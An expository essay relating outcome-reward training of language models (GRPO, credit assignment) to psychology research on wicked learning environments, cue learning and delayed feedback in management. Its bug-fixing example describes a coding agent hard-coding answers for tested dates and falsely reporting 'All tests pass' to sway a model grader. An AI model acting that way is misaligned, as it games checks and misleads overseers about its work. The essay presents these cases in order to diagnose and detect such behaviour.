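# What models learn from delayed outcome rewards in wicked environments

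## Outcome rewards, wicked environments and three things a learner can acquire

An outcome reward is a score for how a task ended, with no judgement of the steps along the way. A student receives one when an exam comes back with only a grade, and a language model receives one when it spends an hour repairing a program and is then scored only on whether the program passes its tests. AI developers now use outcome rewards to train models in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. Psychologists encountered the same situation much earlier in doctors, investors and personnel managers, who also act, wait, and then see only the result.

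A learner that gets a good result may have acquired a real skill, a habit that merely accompanied success, or a way to score well without doing the task. An observer who sees only the score cannot tell which the learner acquired, or whether it would work again elsewhere.

### Learning from a final result

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The learner has a policy, a rule for choosing the next action given everything so far. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the preceding text. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. When the rollout ends, a verifier, which may be a simple program or another model, assigns a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. An update then makes the actions in well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those in badly rewarded ones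 less probable, and the updated policy produces the next batch of rollouts. When the reward comes from an automatic check, for instance one that compares a final answer with the known solution, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

How much should a single success count? That depends on how hard the task was, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, settles the matter by comparison. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which sets the direction and size of the update:

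advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries an algebra problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. If three attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one about −1.73. A success therefore counts three times as much in the policy update when it is the only one in four as when it is one of three. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

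GRPO then gives that one number to every token in the rollout. In the algebra example, the +1.73 goes to the decisive substitution, to a false start that the model later abandoned, and to any incidental phrasing. Working out which actions were responsible for the result is the problem of credit assignment. Zhang (2026) surveys this problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and calls GRPO's equal treatment of tokens a crude approximation that works tolerably for shorter attempts. But attempts are often long. By Zhang's figures, a model may write 500 tokens on a school-level mathematics problem and more than 30,000 on a hard competition problem. In one reported set-up, agents repairing real software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens before receiving a single result.

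The formula's reward term is whatever number the verifier returned, and the formula also has no term for whether the model did the task.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is lacking or misleading (Hogarth 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*). In a wicked environment, people can grow confident in responses that are quite wrong.

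Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact. They argue that learning always involves two settings, one where a person gathers information and another where the person uses it. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches and wicked when it does not. Their example is a personnel manager who hires on a test score. If scores predicted past applicants' performance perfectly, and new applicants resemble the old ones, the match is exact. If scores predicted performance only roughly, with random errors, the match is approximate, but Hogarth and colleagues still count the environment as kind.

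An environment is wicked when the mismatch is systematic. For example, the manager may never have hired anyone who scored below 10, and so doesn't know how such people would have done. Or the local university may lower its admission standards, strong candidates stop applying, and the manager fails to notice. Or everyone who gets the job may also get an excellent mentor, whose help improves their performance, and the manager credits the improvement to the test. In the extreme case, the manager judges candidates by appearance, which has no bearing on the work.

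Wickedness is different from difficulty. Hogarth and colleagues point out that, with enough random noise, a person may predict worse in a kind environment than in a wicked one where some data are missing. But random errors average out over many cases, whereas a manager who hires a thousand more people with scores above 10 still knows nothing about those below. Any errors that remain in a kind environment after the noise averages out must come from the learner, who may have weighted the evidence badly, while in a wicked environment even a perfectly sensible learner can go wrong.

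Hogarth's earlier definition requires feedback to be timely for an environment to be kind. The later one doesn't, so an accurate result that arrives after a year still matches what the learner needs to know. The later definition is more useful for studying delayed rewards because it distinguishes slow feedback from misleading feedback.

It is also a mistake to sort whole professions into kind and wicked. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* quotes Hogarth on emergency room doctors, who treat patients, send them home or to another ward, and rarely see how the treatment turned out. Medicine has plenty of regularities for these doctors to learn, but they seldom get the results, and a hospital could change that by forwarding the outcomes of their cases. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's contrasting example of the meteorologist, who soon finds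 out whether a forecast was right. Similarly, whether a coding task is kind or wicked depends on which tests somebody chooses for it.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders whose intuition works. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning that things a person can observe are stably related to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses can meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect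 it.

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because a skilled player reliably finds the favourable bets, even though that player still loses many hands. They treat wicked environments as an exception that their two conditions don't quite cover, because the learner has plenty of practice and regularities to observe, but the regularities are misleading.

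They also warn that people who succeed by chance in an unpredictable environment tend to believe in their own skill, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A rising reward curve in a training run deserves some of the same suspicion, because it measures success only by the verifier's standard.

### Feedback that confirms itself

A common example of Hogarth's distinction is a waiter in a busy restaurant. The waiter has no time to serve everyone well, so he or she guesses which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. Those customers do tip better, and the waiter concludes that the guesses were right.

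Suppose every customer would tip 20 per cent after good service and 10 per cent after poor service, whatever they were wearing. A waiter who believes that well-dressed people are generous, and so serves them better, will collect 20 per cent from them and 10 per cent from everyone else. The tips will fit this false belief perfectly, every evening, for years. Only an experiment could expose the mistake. For example, the waiter could toss a coin for each table to decide whether to serve it well, so that about half of the badly dressed customers get good service.

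Real waiters do behave somewhat like this. According to Popular Science's *Why People Love Tipping Waiters*, the sociologist Zachary Brewster found that servers chose whom to serve better by predicting how groups of customers would tip. But service seems to affect tips only weakly. Michael Lynn, who interviews diners as they leave restaurants, told Cornell Alumni Magazine that the quality of service explains only about 4 per cent of the differences in tips. So in an actual restaurant, good service probably does less to make the waiter's guesses come true than the example supposes. The guesses may be right for some other reason, but a waiter who always acts on them cannot find out why they are right.

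Kahneman and Klein, like Hogarth and colleagues, cite a grimmer case from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A New York physician in the early twentieth century was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can have the waiter's problem because its own policy produces the attempts it learns from. GRPO partly remedies this by comparing the results of several attempts at the same prompt, but it can compare only what the model tries. If the policy uses algebra on every geometry problem and never draws a diagram, no reward will show that a diagram was quicker.

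### What can be wrong with feedback

Commoncog reproduces a checklist from Hogarth's 2001 book *Educating Intuition* for people who wonder whether to trust their own judgement. The checklist covers whether the feedback was clear, how soon it came, whether a self-fulfilling prophecy could have compromised it, and what part luck played. For long tasks, it also matters how many other actions came between the choice and the result. Together, these give five possible defects, any of which can occur without the others.

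| Defect | In a person's work | In a model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness in time | An investor learns after ten years whether a purchase was sound | A model forecasts an election and the result comes months later |
| Many intervening actions | A manager takes hundreds of decisions before the annual accounts | A coding agent takes 64 turns before the tests run |
| Chance in the result | A good poker bet loses | A sound forecast of 80 per cent meets the one case in five that goes the other way |
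| Errors in scoring | An examiner misreads a right answer | A test suite accepts a program that does not work |
| Missing results for choices not made | A manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | No reward arrives for a method the policy never tries |

People often call both of the first two "delay", but they cause different problems. The election forecast involves a single action and a long wait. The coding agent may finish within minutes, but its result depends on 64 turns. During a long wait, people forget why they made a decision, so Commoncog advises writing it down at the time. A training program needs this advice less because it can store the whole rollout, though the policy may have changed by the time the result arrives. Intervening actions make it hard to tell which action led to the result, however quickly it arrives.

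Randomness in results slows learning without biasing it. People in laboratory tasks often learn poorly from noisy results, but the average over many results still favours the better choice.

Scoring errors need more care, because some behave like chance and some do not. Compare attempts that contain a certain behaviour with attempts that lack it. The difference in their average reward has two parts:

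difference in reward = difference in real success + difference in scoring error

If the verifier errs equally often, and in the same direction, whether or not the behaviour is present, the second part is zero and the learner gets a noisier but still accurate signal about the behaviour. Errors that depend only on whether the result is right shrink the behaviour's measured effect by a factor called Youden's J. If the behaviour itself causes the errors, the second part can outweigh the first, and training then reinforces a behaviour that does no good. More data will not fix this, because the behaviour does increase reward under that verifier, and more data only strengthens the evidence that it does.

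### Competence, superstition and proxy exploitation

Behaviours reinforced by reward can be superstitions, genuine competence or proxy exploitation. A behaviour is a superstition if the average reward would not fall when the learner stopped doing it. Training reinforced it because it accompanied reward, though it causes neither success nor reward. If the reward would fall, the category depends on how the behaviour earns it. Genuine competence earns reward by doing the task. Proxy exploitation, which AI researchers often call reward hacking, earns it through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task. For a given task and verifier, a behaviour can belong to only one of these categories, but a policy can easily include more than one, and a single rollout may contain all three.

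Each definition comes with a test. For superstition, the experimenter removes the habit, or the incidental cue that triggers it, and checks that success and reward stay the same. For proxy exploitation, the experimenter fixes the scoring and checks whether the behaviour still earns reward. For competence, the experimenter keeps the task but changes the training setting around it, and checks whether the skill still works.

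Suppose a coding agent is trained to fix bugs. It receives a bug report and a repository (the folder that holds a program's files), works for dozens of turns, and earns a reward of 1 if all the repository's tests pass. It passes the tests for 30 bugs out of 100 before training and 80 afterwards. After training, its rollouts on one bug, a function that misreads dates, contain three new behaviours. First, the agent reproduces the fault, traces it to the line that confuses day with month, and corrects the logic. Second, it lists the folder's contents twice before every edit. Third, in some rollouts it leaves the faulty logic unchanged and adds a rule that returns the expected answer for only the dates in the tests.

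The experimenters should fix the scoring first, because they can't measure real success until they do. They lock the test files and write new tests with different dates, then do the same for the other bugs. Suppose the trained agent now passes on 55 of 100, while the untrained model still passes on 30. The apparent gain from training has halved, from 50 to 25. The rule for the tested dates earns nothing under the new tests, so it was proxy exploitation. Exploitation doesn't require any intent to deceive. A hasty repair also counts if training reinforced it because it happened to satisfy thin tests. The new tests may also reject a sound repair that works in an unexpected way, so someone should read a sample of the failures before calling all 25 lost passes exploitation.

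Next, the experimenters block the second listing of the folder, and the agent still passes on 55. The habit didn't help the repairs or the reward. The agent most likely acquired it because it was present when something else succeeded.

Finally, they give the agent bugs from unfamiliar repositories in another programming language, again with sound tests. If it passes on 48 and the untrained model passes on 28, most of the real gain has transferred, and the agent has learned something about finding faults. The comparison needs the untrained model's score because the new bugs may be easier or harder than the old ones.

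A failure at this last step would be harder to interpret. Kahneman and Klein observe that experts are usually skilled at only some of their tasks. Weather forecasters, for example, predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. An agent might likewise have a real but narrow skill. It might also have relied on an incidental cue in the training repositories, such as tests named after the faulty file. An agent that follows these names does repair the program, so it isn't exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Following them also causes its success, so the habit isn't a superstition. But it isn't competence either, because competence must survive the loss of an incidental cue. The three definitions are mutually exclusive, but they don't cover this case. Renaming the tests in the training repositories and running the agent again would show whether it relied on the names.

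Which heading a behaviour falls under can also depend on the verifier. Suppose the agent ends every rollout with the sentence "All tests pass", whether or not it has run them. If the verifier is a program that runs the tests itself, the sentence has no effect on the reward and is a superstition. If the verifier is instead a second language model that reads the agent's report and can be swayed by it, the same sentence is proxy exploitation.

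## How people learn to predict from uncertain cues

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied a simplified version of the doctor's or personnel manager's problem in the laboratory. Participants see a few imperfect cues, make a prediction, find out the right answer and go on to the next case. The task is called multiple-cue probability learning. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 works on it and its single-cue version.

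In experiments on learning from uncertain cues, the experimenter decides how each cue relates to the answer, and so can compare what participants learned with what they could have learned. Participants see the answer within seconds, so delay is not a factor. The remaining difficulty is that the answer depends partly on chance, which people handle rather badly.

### One trial after another

*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) reports one of the larger experiments, with 972 students at Indiana University. Each student sat in a booth in front of a screen. On each of 300 trials, a square or triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars appeared, and the student had three seconds to predict whether a left or right arrow would follow. The correct arrow then appeared for two seconds, with the figure and the prediction still in view, and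 the next trial began a fifth of a second later. Castellan told the students that the figures might help, that nobody could be right every time, and that their predictions would not affect the arrows.

In one version of the task, the direction of the bars helped predict the arrow, but the shape was unrelated to it. One direction of bars preceded a particular arrow 83 per cent of the time, and the other direction preceded the opposite arrow 81 per cent of the time. A student who always followed the bars would have been right on about 82 per cent of trials. Students who received only outcome feedback, meaning the correct answers, were right on 61 per cent of the first 100 trials and 74 per cent of the last 100. By then the shape had almost no effect on their predictions.

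In the other version, the shape was a weak cue and the bars a stronger one. The best policy was still to follow the bars and ignore the shape, and it would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. But when the two cues disagreed, students followed the shape on about a quarter of the last 100 trials, and they finished at 71 per cent correct.

People don't always discard a useless cue so completely. In a later experiment by Castellan, which Holzworth summarises, 595 undergraduates worked through 400 trials with up to several irrelevant cues. The irrelevant cues lowered performance, and the effect shrank with practice but never disappeared. Proxy exploitation isn't possible in these tasks, because the feedback is the right answer itself and people can score well only by predicting well.

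Many experiments use numbers instead of arrows. In 1965 Todd and Hammond showed 72 undergraduates cards with a circle on them. The participants had to estimate a number printed on the back of each card from three cues: the size of the circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. With numbers, an experimenter can measure how far off each estimate was and which cues it depended on.

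### Knowing the cues and using them consistently

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgement as a lens, with the cues in the middle, the thing to be predicted on one side and the person's judgement on the other. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, gives the example of a physician. Even an expert can't reliably diagnose an illness unless the patient's symptoms indicate it, and the diagnosis then depends on how the physician uses those symptoms.

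To put numbers on this, researchers fit two linear rules to the same cues. One predicts the right answers, and the other predicts the person's judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that connects the two:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgements and the right answers. Re is predictability, or how closely the best linear rule follows the right answers. Rs is consistency, or how closely the person's judgements follow the person's own rule. G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two rules, which measures whether the person gives the cues the right relative weights. C is the correlation between what the two rules leave unexplained. It rises above zero when, for instance, the person uses a cue that the researcher left out. In most laboratory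 tasks C is close to zero, and achievement is then matching times predictability times consistency.

A personnel manager might predict performance from a test, an interview and a work sample, where predictability is 0.90. The manager has learned almost exactly how much weight each cue deserves, so matching is 0.95. But recent cases and passing moods sway individual judgements, so consistency is only 0.60. Achievement is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.51. A colleague who understands the cues much less well (matching 0.75) but applies that understanding almost mechanically (consistency 0.95) reaches 0.64. If the first manager wrote down the rule and a clerk applied it with perfect consistency, achievement would rise to about 0.86.

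Real judges show the same pattern in a milder form. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 task environments (249 in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008) and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, matching was 0.81, consistency 0.80 and achievement 0.55. A formula that applied each judge's own rule consistently would have reached an achievement of 0.64. So on average, people lost about as much by applying their rules inconsistently as by having the wrong rules.

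In an early experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues whose correct weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. According to Holzworth's summary, the participants' own weights averaged about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, and their achievement was 0.73 out of a possible 0.83. Their consistency was about 0.90. Dividing 0.73 by 0.83 and then by 0.90 gives matching of roughly 0.98, but this is a rough estimate because it uses rounded averages. Participants had learned nearly everything about the cues from outcome feedback alone, and most of their remaining shortfall came from applying that knowledge inconsistently.

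### When the right answer does harm

If inconsistency is a large part of the problem, more outcome feedback may not fix it. Hammond, Summers and Deane tested this in 1973 with 30 undergraduates. Some received the correct answer after every trial, some received information about how the task worked, and others received both. Holzworth reports, without giving group scores, that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance.

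People who saw the outcomes as well as the description of the task did worse than those who had only the description, though they could have matched them by ignoring the outcomes. However, the experiment was small, and its participants had already learned what they needed to know from the experimenter, so it doesn't show that outcomes are useless to someone who starts with nothing. Todd and Hammond's experiment with the circles, which had made much the same comparison with 72 people, found that adding outcomes to information about the cues neither helped nor harmed. The evidence that outcomes add little to a good description of the task is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

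Hammond and Summers had argued a year earlier that people need both knowledge of a task and control over how they apply it, and that poor performance often comes from weak control. Outcome feedback, even when correct, can weaken control because it prompts people to adjust their rule after every trial. Suppose a card's cues imply a value of 50 and the number on the back is 60. The person cannot tell from that one card whether their rule is slightly wrong or the extra 10 is due to chance.

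Suppose the person's rule is perfect. The values it gives vary from card to card with a standard deviation of 10, and chance adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. Predictability is then 0.71, and someone who sticks to the rule achieves 0.71. Now suppose the person adds a running correction to each judgement and, after each card, changes it by the full amount of the last error. The correction always equals the chance error on the previous card, which doesn't help predict the next one. Matching is still perfect, but half of the variance in the person's judgements is now noise, so consistency falls to 0.71 and achievement to 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50. Changing the correction by half of each error gives an achievement of 0.61, and changing it by a tenth gives 0.69, because smaller changes average the chance errors over more cards.

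The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in his 1980 paper *In one word: Not from experience* that people struggle to learn from uncertain cues less because of the feedback than because they expect to find a rule that works every time. Any rule will sometimes fail in an uncertain task, but people take a single failure as evidence against a sensible rule and try another.

Some older experiments fit this account. Peterson and Ulehla suspected that people in prediction tasks keep looking for patterns in the sequence, so they had 21 participants generate the events by throwing a die, which made a pattern implausible. They chose the likelier event more often than 21 others who faced a prearranged sequence. Earle told some participants to go by quick impressions and others to reason slowly, with pencil and paper. The slow reasoners did better when the cues predicted the answer perfectly,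 but the quick ones did better when predictability dropped to 0.95.

Paying people to predict well can make their predictions worse. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who gave participants a rule that was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants with an incentive to do well were more willing to abandon the rule, and did worse than those without an incentive.

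### How far noise explains the problem

Across the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people's judgements were about as consistent in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. If people chased noise, their judgements should have been less consistent in the noisier tasks. The correlation between predictability and consistency was 0.08, and between predictability and matching it was −0.01. Relative to what the cues allowed, people also did about equally well in both kinds of environment.

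This objection is serious but not decisive. The environments also differed in their cues, their participants and whether anyone received feedback at all, and these differences could hide a real effect of noise. An experiment that changes only the noise is a better test. Connolly and Miklausich ran a similar experiment in 1973, but they varied the error in the feedback rather than the noise in the task. They put three levels of error into the answers that participants received afterwards. Holzworth reports that more error meant worse performance, mainly because participants lost control over their judgements. What people had learned from accurate answers also seemed more stable. The experimenters were imitating practical work, where the reported result is often wrong, and their experiment is the closest in this literature to training with a verifier that makes random mistakes.

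Noise can't be the only reason people struggle to learn from outcomes. In *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, Adelman compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, which describes how the cues relate to the answer or how the person is using them. When the task's subject matter gave no hints about the cues, cognitive feedback produced higher achievement even if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. Participants who saw only outcomes then had no noise to mislead them, but they still had to work out the rule themselves.

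Ignoring outcomes is also risky, because the rule sometimes changes. Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 29 nurses 100 trials with cues weighted 2/3, 1/3 and 0, then reversed the weights and kept the rest of the task the same. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the reversal they did not do so until the third block of 20. A person who corrects by a tenth of each error would also be slow to notice the change, and one who never looks at results would not notice it at all.

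### A score instead of an answer

Outcome feedback contains more information than the outcome rewards that train a language model. A participant who estimates 50 and then sees an outcome of 60 can work out the size and direction of the error, but a reward of 0 doesn't indicate either.

The 1991 experiments by Hogarth and colleagues come closer to the model's situation. On each trial, participants saw a number W and chose another number Q. They never saw the correct value, D, which was 20 × W − 1,020 plus a random error. They saw only points:

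points = 500 − a × (Q − D)²

The experimenters told participants to earn as many points as they could but did not explain the scoring formula. The constant a in that formula sets how heavily errors are penalized. A miss of 50 scores 475 points when a is 0.01 and −750 when a is 0.50. A participant who scores −750 cannot tell from that score alone whether the choice was poor or the scoring was severe.

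Over five experiments, people learned best when the grading was neither very lenient nor very harsh. When grading is very lenient (a near zero), almost every choice earns close to 500, so there is little to learn from. When it is very harsh (a large), scores differ sharply between good and bad choices but are mostly negative. Hogarth and colleagues reasoned that negative scores make people drop a strategy and look for another. Most of the alternatives are worse, so performance suffers at least in the short run. They predicted that harsher grading would help if its discouraging effect were removed, and it did. Incentives improved performance under lenient grading but not under harsh grading, much as they had led people to abandon the 70 per cent rule.

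### When more feedback doesn't help

Telling people about the cues helped in some experiments with numbers. In 1965, Newton had participants predict students' grades from four cues and found that they improved when they learned how strongly each cue was related to the grades. Castellan tested whether this also worked with shapes and arrows and found that it mostly did not.

Most of Castellan's 32 groups received a message every 10 or 20 trials, in addition to seeing the correct arrow on every trial. Depending on the group, the message reported the percentage of correct predictions, the weight each cue deserved, the weight the student had been giving each cue, or both sets of weights. It covered the last few trials, all trials so far, or both. Castellan concluded that no kind of message improved performance, and that every kind except the percentage made it worse.

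The second half of that conclusion needs qualifying, because the kind of message made no systematic difference to accuracy. In the last 100 trials of the task with a useless shape, the groups with messages were right between 70 and 77 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the group without. In the other task, the groups with messages scored between 66 and 72 per cent, against 71 per cent for the group without. The harm was mostly early on, in how firmly students followed the cues. The experiment also doesn't directly test the claim that outcomes do harm, because every student saw the right answer on every trial. Castellan had no group like Hammond's, which received only a description of the task.

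Knowing the weights may have helped with grades but not with arrows because students in Castellan's experiment couldn't use a weight until they had worked out what the cue meant. A message might tell them that the direction of the bars had a weight of 0.60, but not whether vertical bars meant left or right.

In three experiments, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, found that much of the difficulty was working out each cue's polarity, or whether it points up or down. Extra feedback helped in tasks with categories when it let participants infer polarity. Once they knew the polarity, participants seemed to add the cues together in a simple linear way, even though the researchers had built a nonlinear environment.

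People also find polarity, whether a cue counts for or against an outcome, the hardest thing to learn. Brehmer showed in 1973 that they learn positive relations faster than negative ones. In eight experiments, Rolison found clear signs of explicit hypothesis testing when people learned a negative cue, but not when they learned a positive one. Most people will guess correctly that a higher test score is better, but the polarity of a personality trait is less obvious. Evans, Clibbens and Harris (2005) therefore used personality traits in *Prior belief and polarity in multicue learning*. Participants predicted success in an occupation from a personality profile, without knowing which traits counted for or against a candidate, or which were irrelevant. Feedback that supplies the sign of a cue saves the learner from having to work it out, while a weight without a sign leaves that work to the learner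 and adds another number to think about.

### Why confidence grows without skill

All these participants learned the outcome of every prediction. A personnel manager doesn't, and Einhorn and Hogarth showed in *Psychological Review* in 1978 why this matters. Studies of clinicians had found that their predictions had low validity, sometimes none, yet people kept trusting their own judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that confidence grows with the successes people see, and that people can see many successes without having any skill.

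Suppose a call centre and a research laboratory each have 1,000 applicants and hire 200 of them after an interview. The call centre's work is fairly easy, and 600 of its applicants would do it well, but its manager's interviews are no better than choosing at random. The laboratory's work is hard, and only 100 of its applicants could do it. Its manager is a good judge of applicants and hires 60 of those 100.

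| | Call centre | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Hired, and succeed | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Rejected, but would have succeeded | 480 of 800 (60%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The interviews at the laboratory are useful, because the people hired are six times as likely to succeed as the people rejected. At the call centre, the two groups are equally likely to succeed. Neither manager sees how the rejected applicants would have done. The call centre's manager sees 120 successes and 80 failures among the people hired, and has every reason to feel like a good judge of people. The laboratory's manager sees 60 successes and 140 failures, and may well give up interviewing.

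Experience widens the gap. After ten such rounds, the call centre's manager can look back on 1,200 good hires. If the company also trains its recruits well, so that 80 per cent of them succeed, the number rises to 1,600, but the interviews are still worthless. The feedback never includes the comparison that would expose the mistake, even though it is prompt, accurate and free of noise.

To test its interviews, the call centre could hire 50 rejected applicants at random. About 30 would do well, the same 60 per cent as among the people its manager picked. If the laboratory did the same, only two or three would do well. Few employers will run such an experiment, because a manager who believes in the interviews expects the rejected applicants to fail and cost the company money.

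### From people to trained models

The tendency to chase noise is the finding that carries over least to language models. A participant sees a few hundred trials and often holds an explicit hypothesis, so one surprising arrow can change every later prediction. A model's training involves far more attempts, and each update changes the probabilities of its actions only a little, so the model is more like the person who corrects by a tenth of each error than the one who corrects by all of it. A model may write down a hypothesis while it works on a problem, but it starts the next attempt without that hypothesis, except to the extent that an update has made the same idea more likely to recur.

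Harsh grading also affects a model trained with GRPO less than it affects a person, who can be discouraged by a large negative score. If the model played the points game of Hogarth and colleagues, subtracting the group mean would remove the 500, and dividing by the standard deviation would remove the constant a. The updates would be the same whether a miss of 50 earned 475 points or −750.

The call centre's manager becomes overconfident by counting successes without comparing them with the number to expect. GRPO makes that comparison automatically. If a model uses the same method in every attempt at a problem and succeeds in 60 per cent of them, the positive and negative advantages cancel, so the method gets no net reinforcement. Methods that the model rarely tries, however, are like the rejected applicants, because training seldom shows how well they work. If the policy picks a better method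 only once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of including it.

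## How people and simulated managers learn when results come late

Participants in the cue-learning experiments saw each answer within seconds, before making the next prediction. Managers rarely see the result of one decision before they have to make another. A change in how a factory runs may take a year to show its full effect, and the manager makes many other changes in the meantime. The early effect can also be the opposite of the lasting one.

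### Why pressure seems to work

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied the electronic components division of a large US carmaker. They drew on 64 interviews with 56 people, from machine operators to the head of the division. Before a reform, managers checked output per worker every day and punished supervisors who missed their targets. Supervisors therefore avoided stopping machines for maintenance, even when much of the output was defective.

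If a crew spends 36 hours a week on production and 4 on maintenance, and makes 10 good parts per production hour, it makes 360 a week. When the manager demands more, the crew quietly drops the maintenance, and output rises to 400 at once. If the neglect then lowers productivity by 2 per cent a month, output stays above its old level for five months and falls to 354 in the sixth.

The manager sees the jump in output but not the missed maintenance, which the workers have reason to hide, and concludes that the crew had been slacking. When output falls six months later, the crew seems to be slacking again. More pressure brings another quick gain, from overtime or shorter breaks. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. One of their interviewees had to report to his boss every hour until a late piece of work met its specifications. The team was already working around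 the clock, and the reports took up its time. It soon solved the problem, and the boss took this as proof that stepping in had been right.

The way faults build up also hides the damage from cutting repairs. If a plant repairs ten causes of defects a month while six new ones appear, its managers can cut repairs to seven and still see defects decline, so they learn that cutting repairs is safe. Faults start to accumulate only when repairs drop below six, and by then managers have seen several cuts do no visible harm.

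The division did escape, cutting the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. One supervisor credited the change to fixing problems instead of looking for someone to punish. The same executive also tried to speed up product development, with much less success. Engineers said they had no time for the new methods, while senior managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. Repenning and Sterman chose these two programmes because their results differed sharply, and they interviewed people after both had ended. Their study explains how the false belief can arise and last, but not how common it is.

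Pressure did raise output by the managers' measure. The habit of applying it comes close to proxy exploitation, because each day's output was counted before the damage appeared, and the habit raised the count without anyone understanding why. A coding agent's reward has the same flaw if a patch passes today's tests but makes the program harder to maintain next year.

### A misjudged delay

It would be easy to put all this down to careless managers. But simulated managers that make full use of their data fall into the same trap, as Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman found in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, a conference paper from 2002. Their manager divides 100 units of resources among three activities. In the factory's terms, these could be improvement (I), production (P) and maintenance (M):

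payoff = I^(1/2) × P^(1/3) × M^(1/6)

The best split is 50 units for improvement, 33.3 for production and 16.7 for maintenance, which gives a payoff of 36.4. The payoff rises smoothly to this single peak, so the task is far easier than most real ones. A manager who chose a split at random and never changed it would average 74.5 per cent of the best payoff.

Rahmandad and colleagues gave the manager four learning rules, ranging from a simple habit to a statistical method that starts with the correct formula and only has to estimate the exponents. They ran each for 240 periods, or twenty years if a period is a month. With no delay, all four came close to the best payoff. They then delayed the effect of improvement by up to 16 periods, while the manager still assumed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four rules fell below 74.5 per cent, so the manager would have done better picking a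 split at random.

In 3,000 further runs, Rahmandad and colleagues varied the true delay and the manager's estimate of it between 0 and 16 periods. They also varied the settings of each rule. The table gives payoffs as a percentage of the best possible payoff.

| Rule | How it learns | No delay | Varied delays and estimates | Points lost per period of misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Favours activities that received more resources when payoffs were high | 93.8 | 76.6 | 0.7 |
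| Myopic search | Tries nearby splits and moves towards any that beats the recent average | 97.4 | 62.8 | 1.2 |
| Correlation | Does more of whatever has risen and fallen with the payoff | 99.8 | 76.5 | 1.8 |
| Regression | Fits the correct formula to all past data | 99.7 | 84.5 | 2.6 |

Regression did best on average, but it also lost the most for each period of error in the assumed delay. Although its formula was correct, the error caused it to match payoffs with the wrong decisions.

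The formula itself shows how a delay can reverse the lesson. Consider a manager who spends 30 units on improvement, 45 on production and 25 on maintenance. That is too little improvement, and it pays 33.3. The manager can move 10 units in either direction:

| Change | Payoff before | Payoff at once | Payoff after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From production to improvement | 33.3 | 30.6 | 35.4 |
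| From improvement to production | 33.3 | 35.6 | 29.1 |

A manager who expects immediate results will make the second change. Many of the simulated managers then settled on a split despite the later fall in payoff. If a manager shifts resources gradually, each month brings a gain from the latest shift and a loss from shifts made long before. Eventually the two cancel, and a further shift to production no longer helps. A shift back to improvement lowers the payoff at once. Since neither direction seems to help, the current split appears to be the best available. The simulated manager also experiments less when recent experiments haven't raised the payoff, so it stops searching.

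Rahmandad and colleagues leave learning about the delay out of their model. They accept that a sensible manager would question the assumed delay as well as the split, but they doubt that learning the delay would be easy. A manager can't tell from the payoffs that the dates are wrong, and one who doesn't know the best possible payoff has no reason to think anything is missing. They note that the delay in capital investment took decades to determine.

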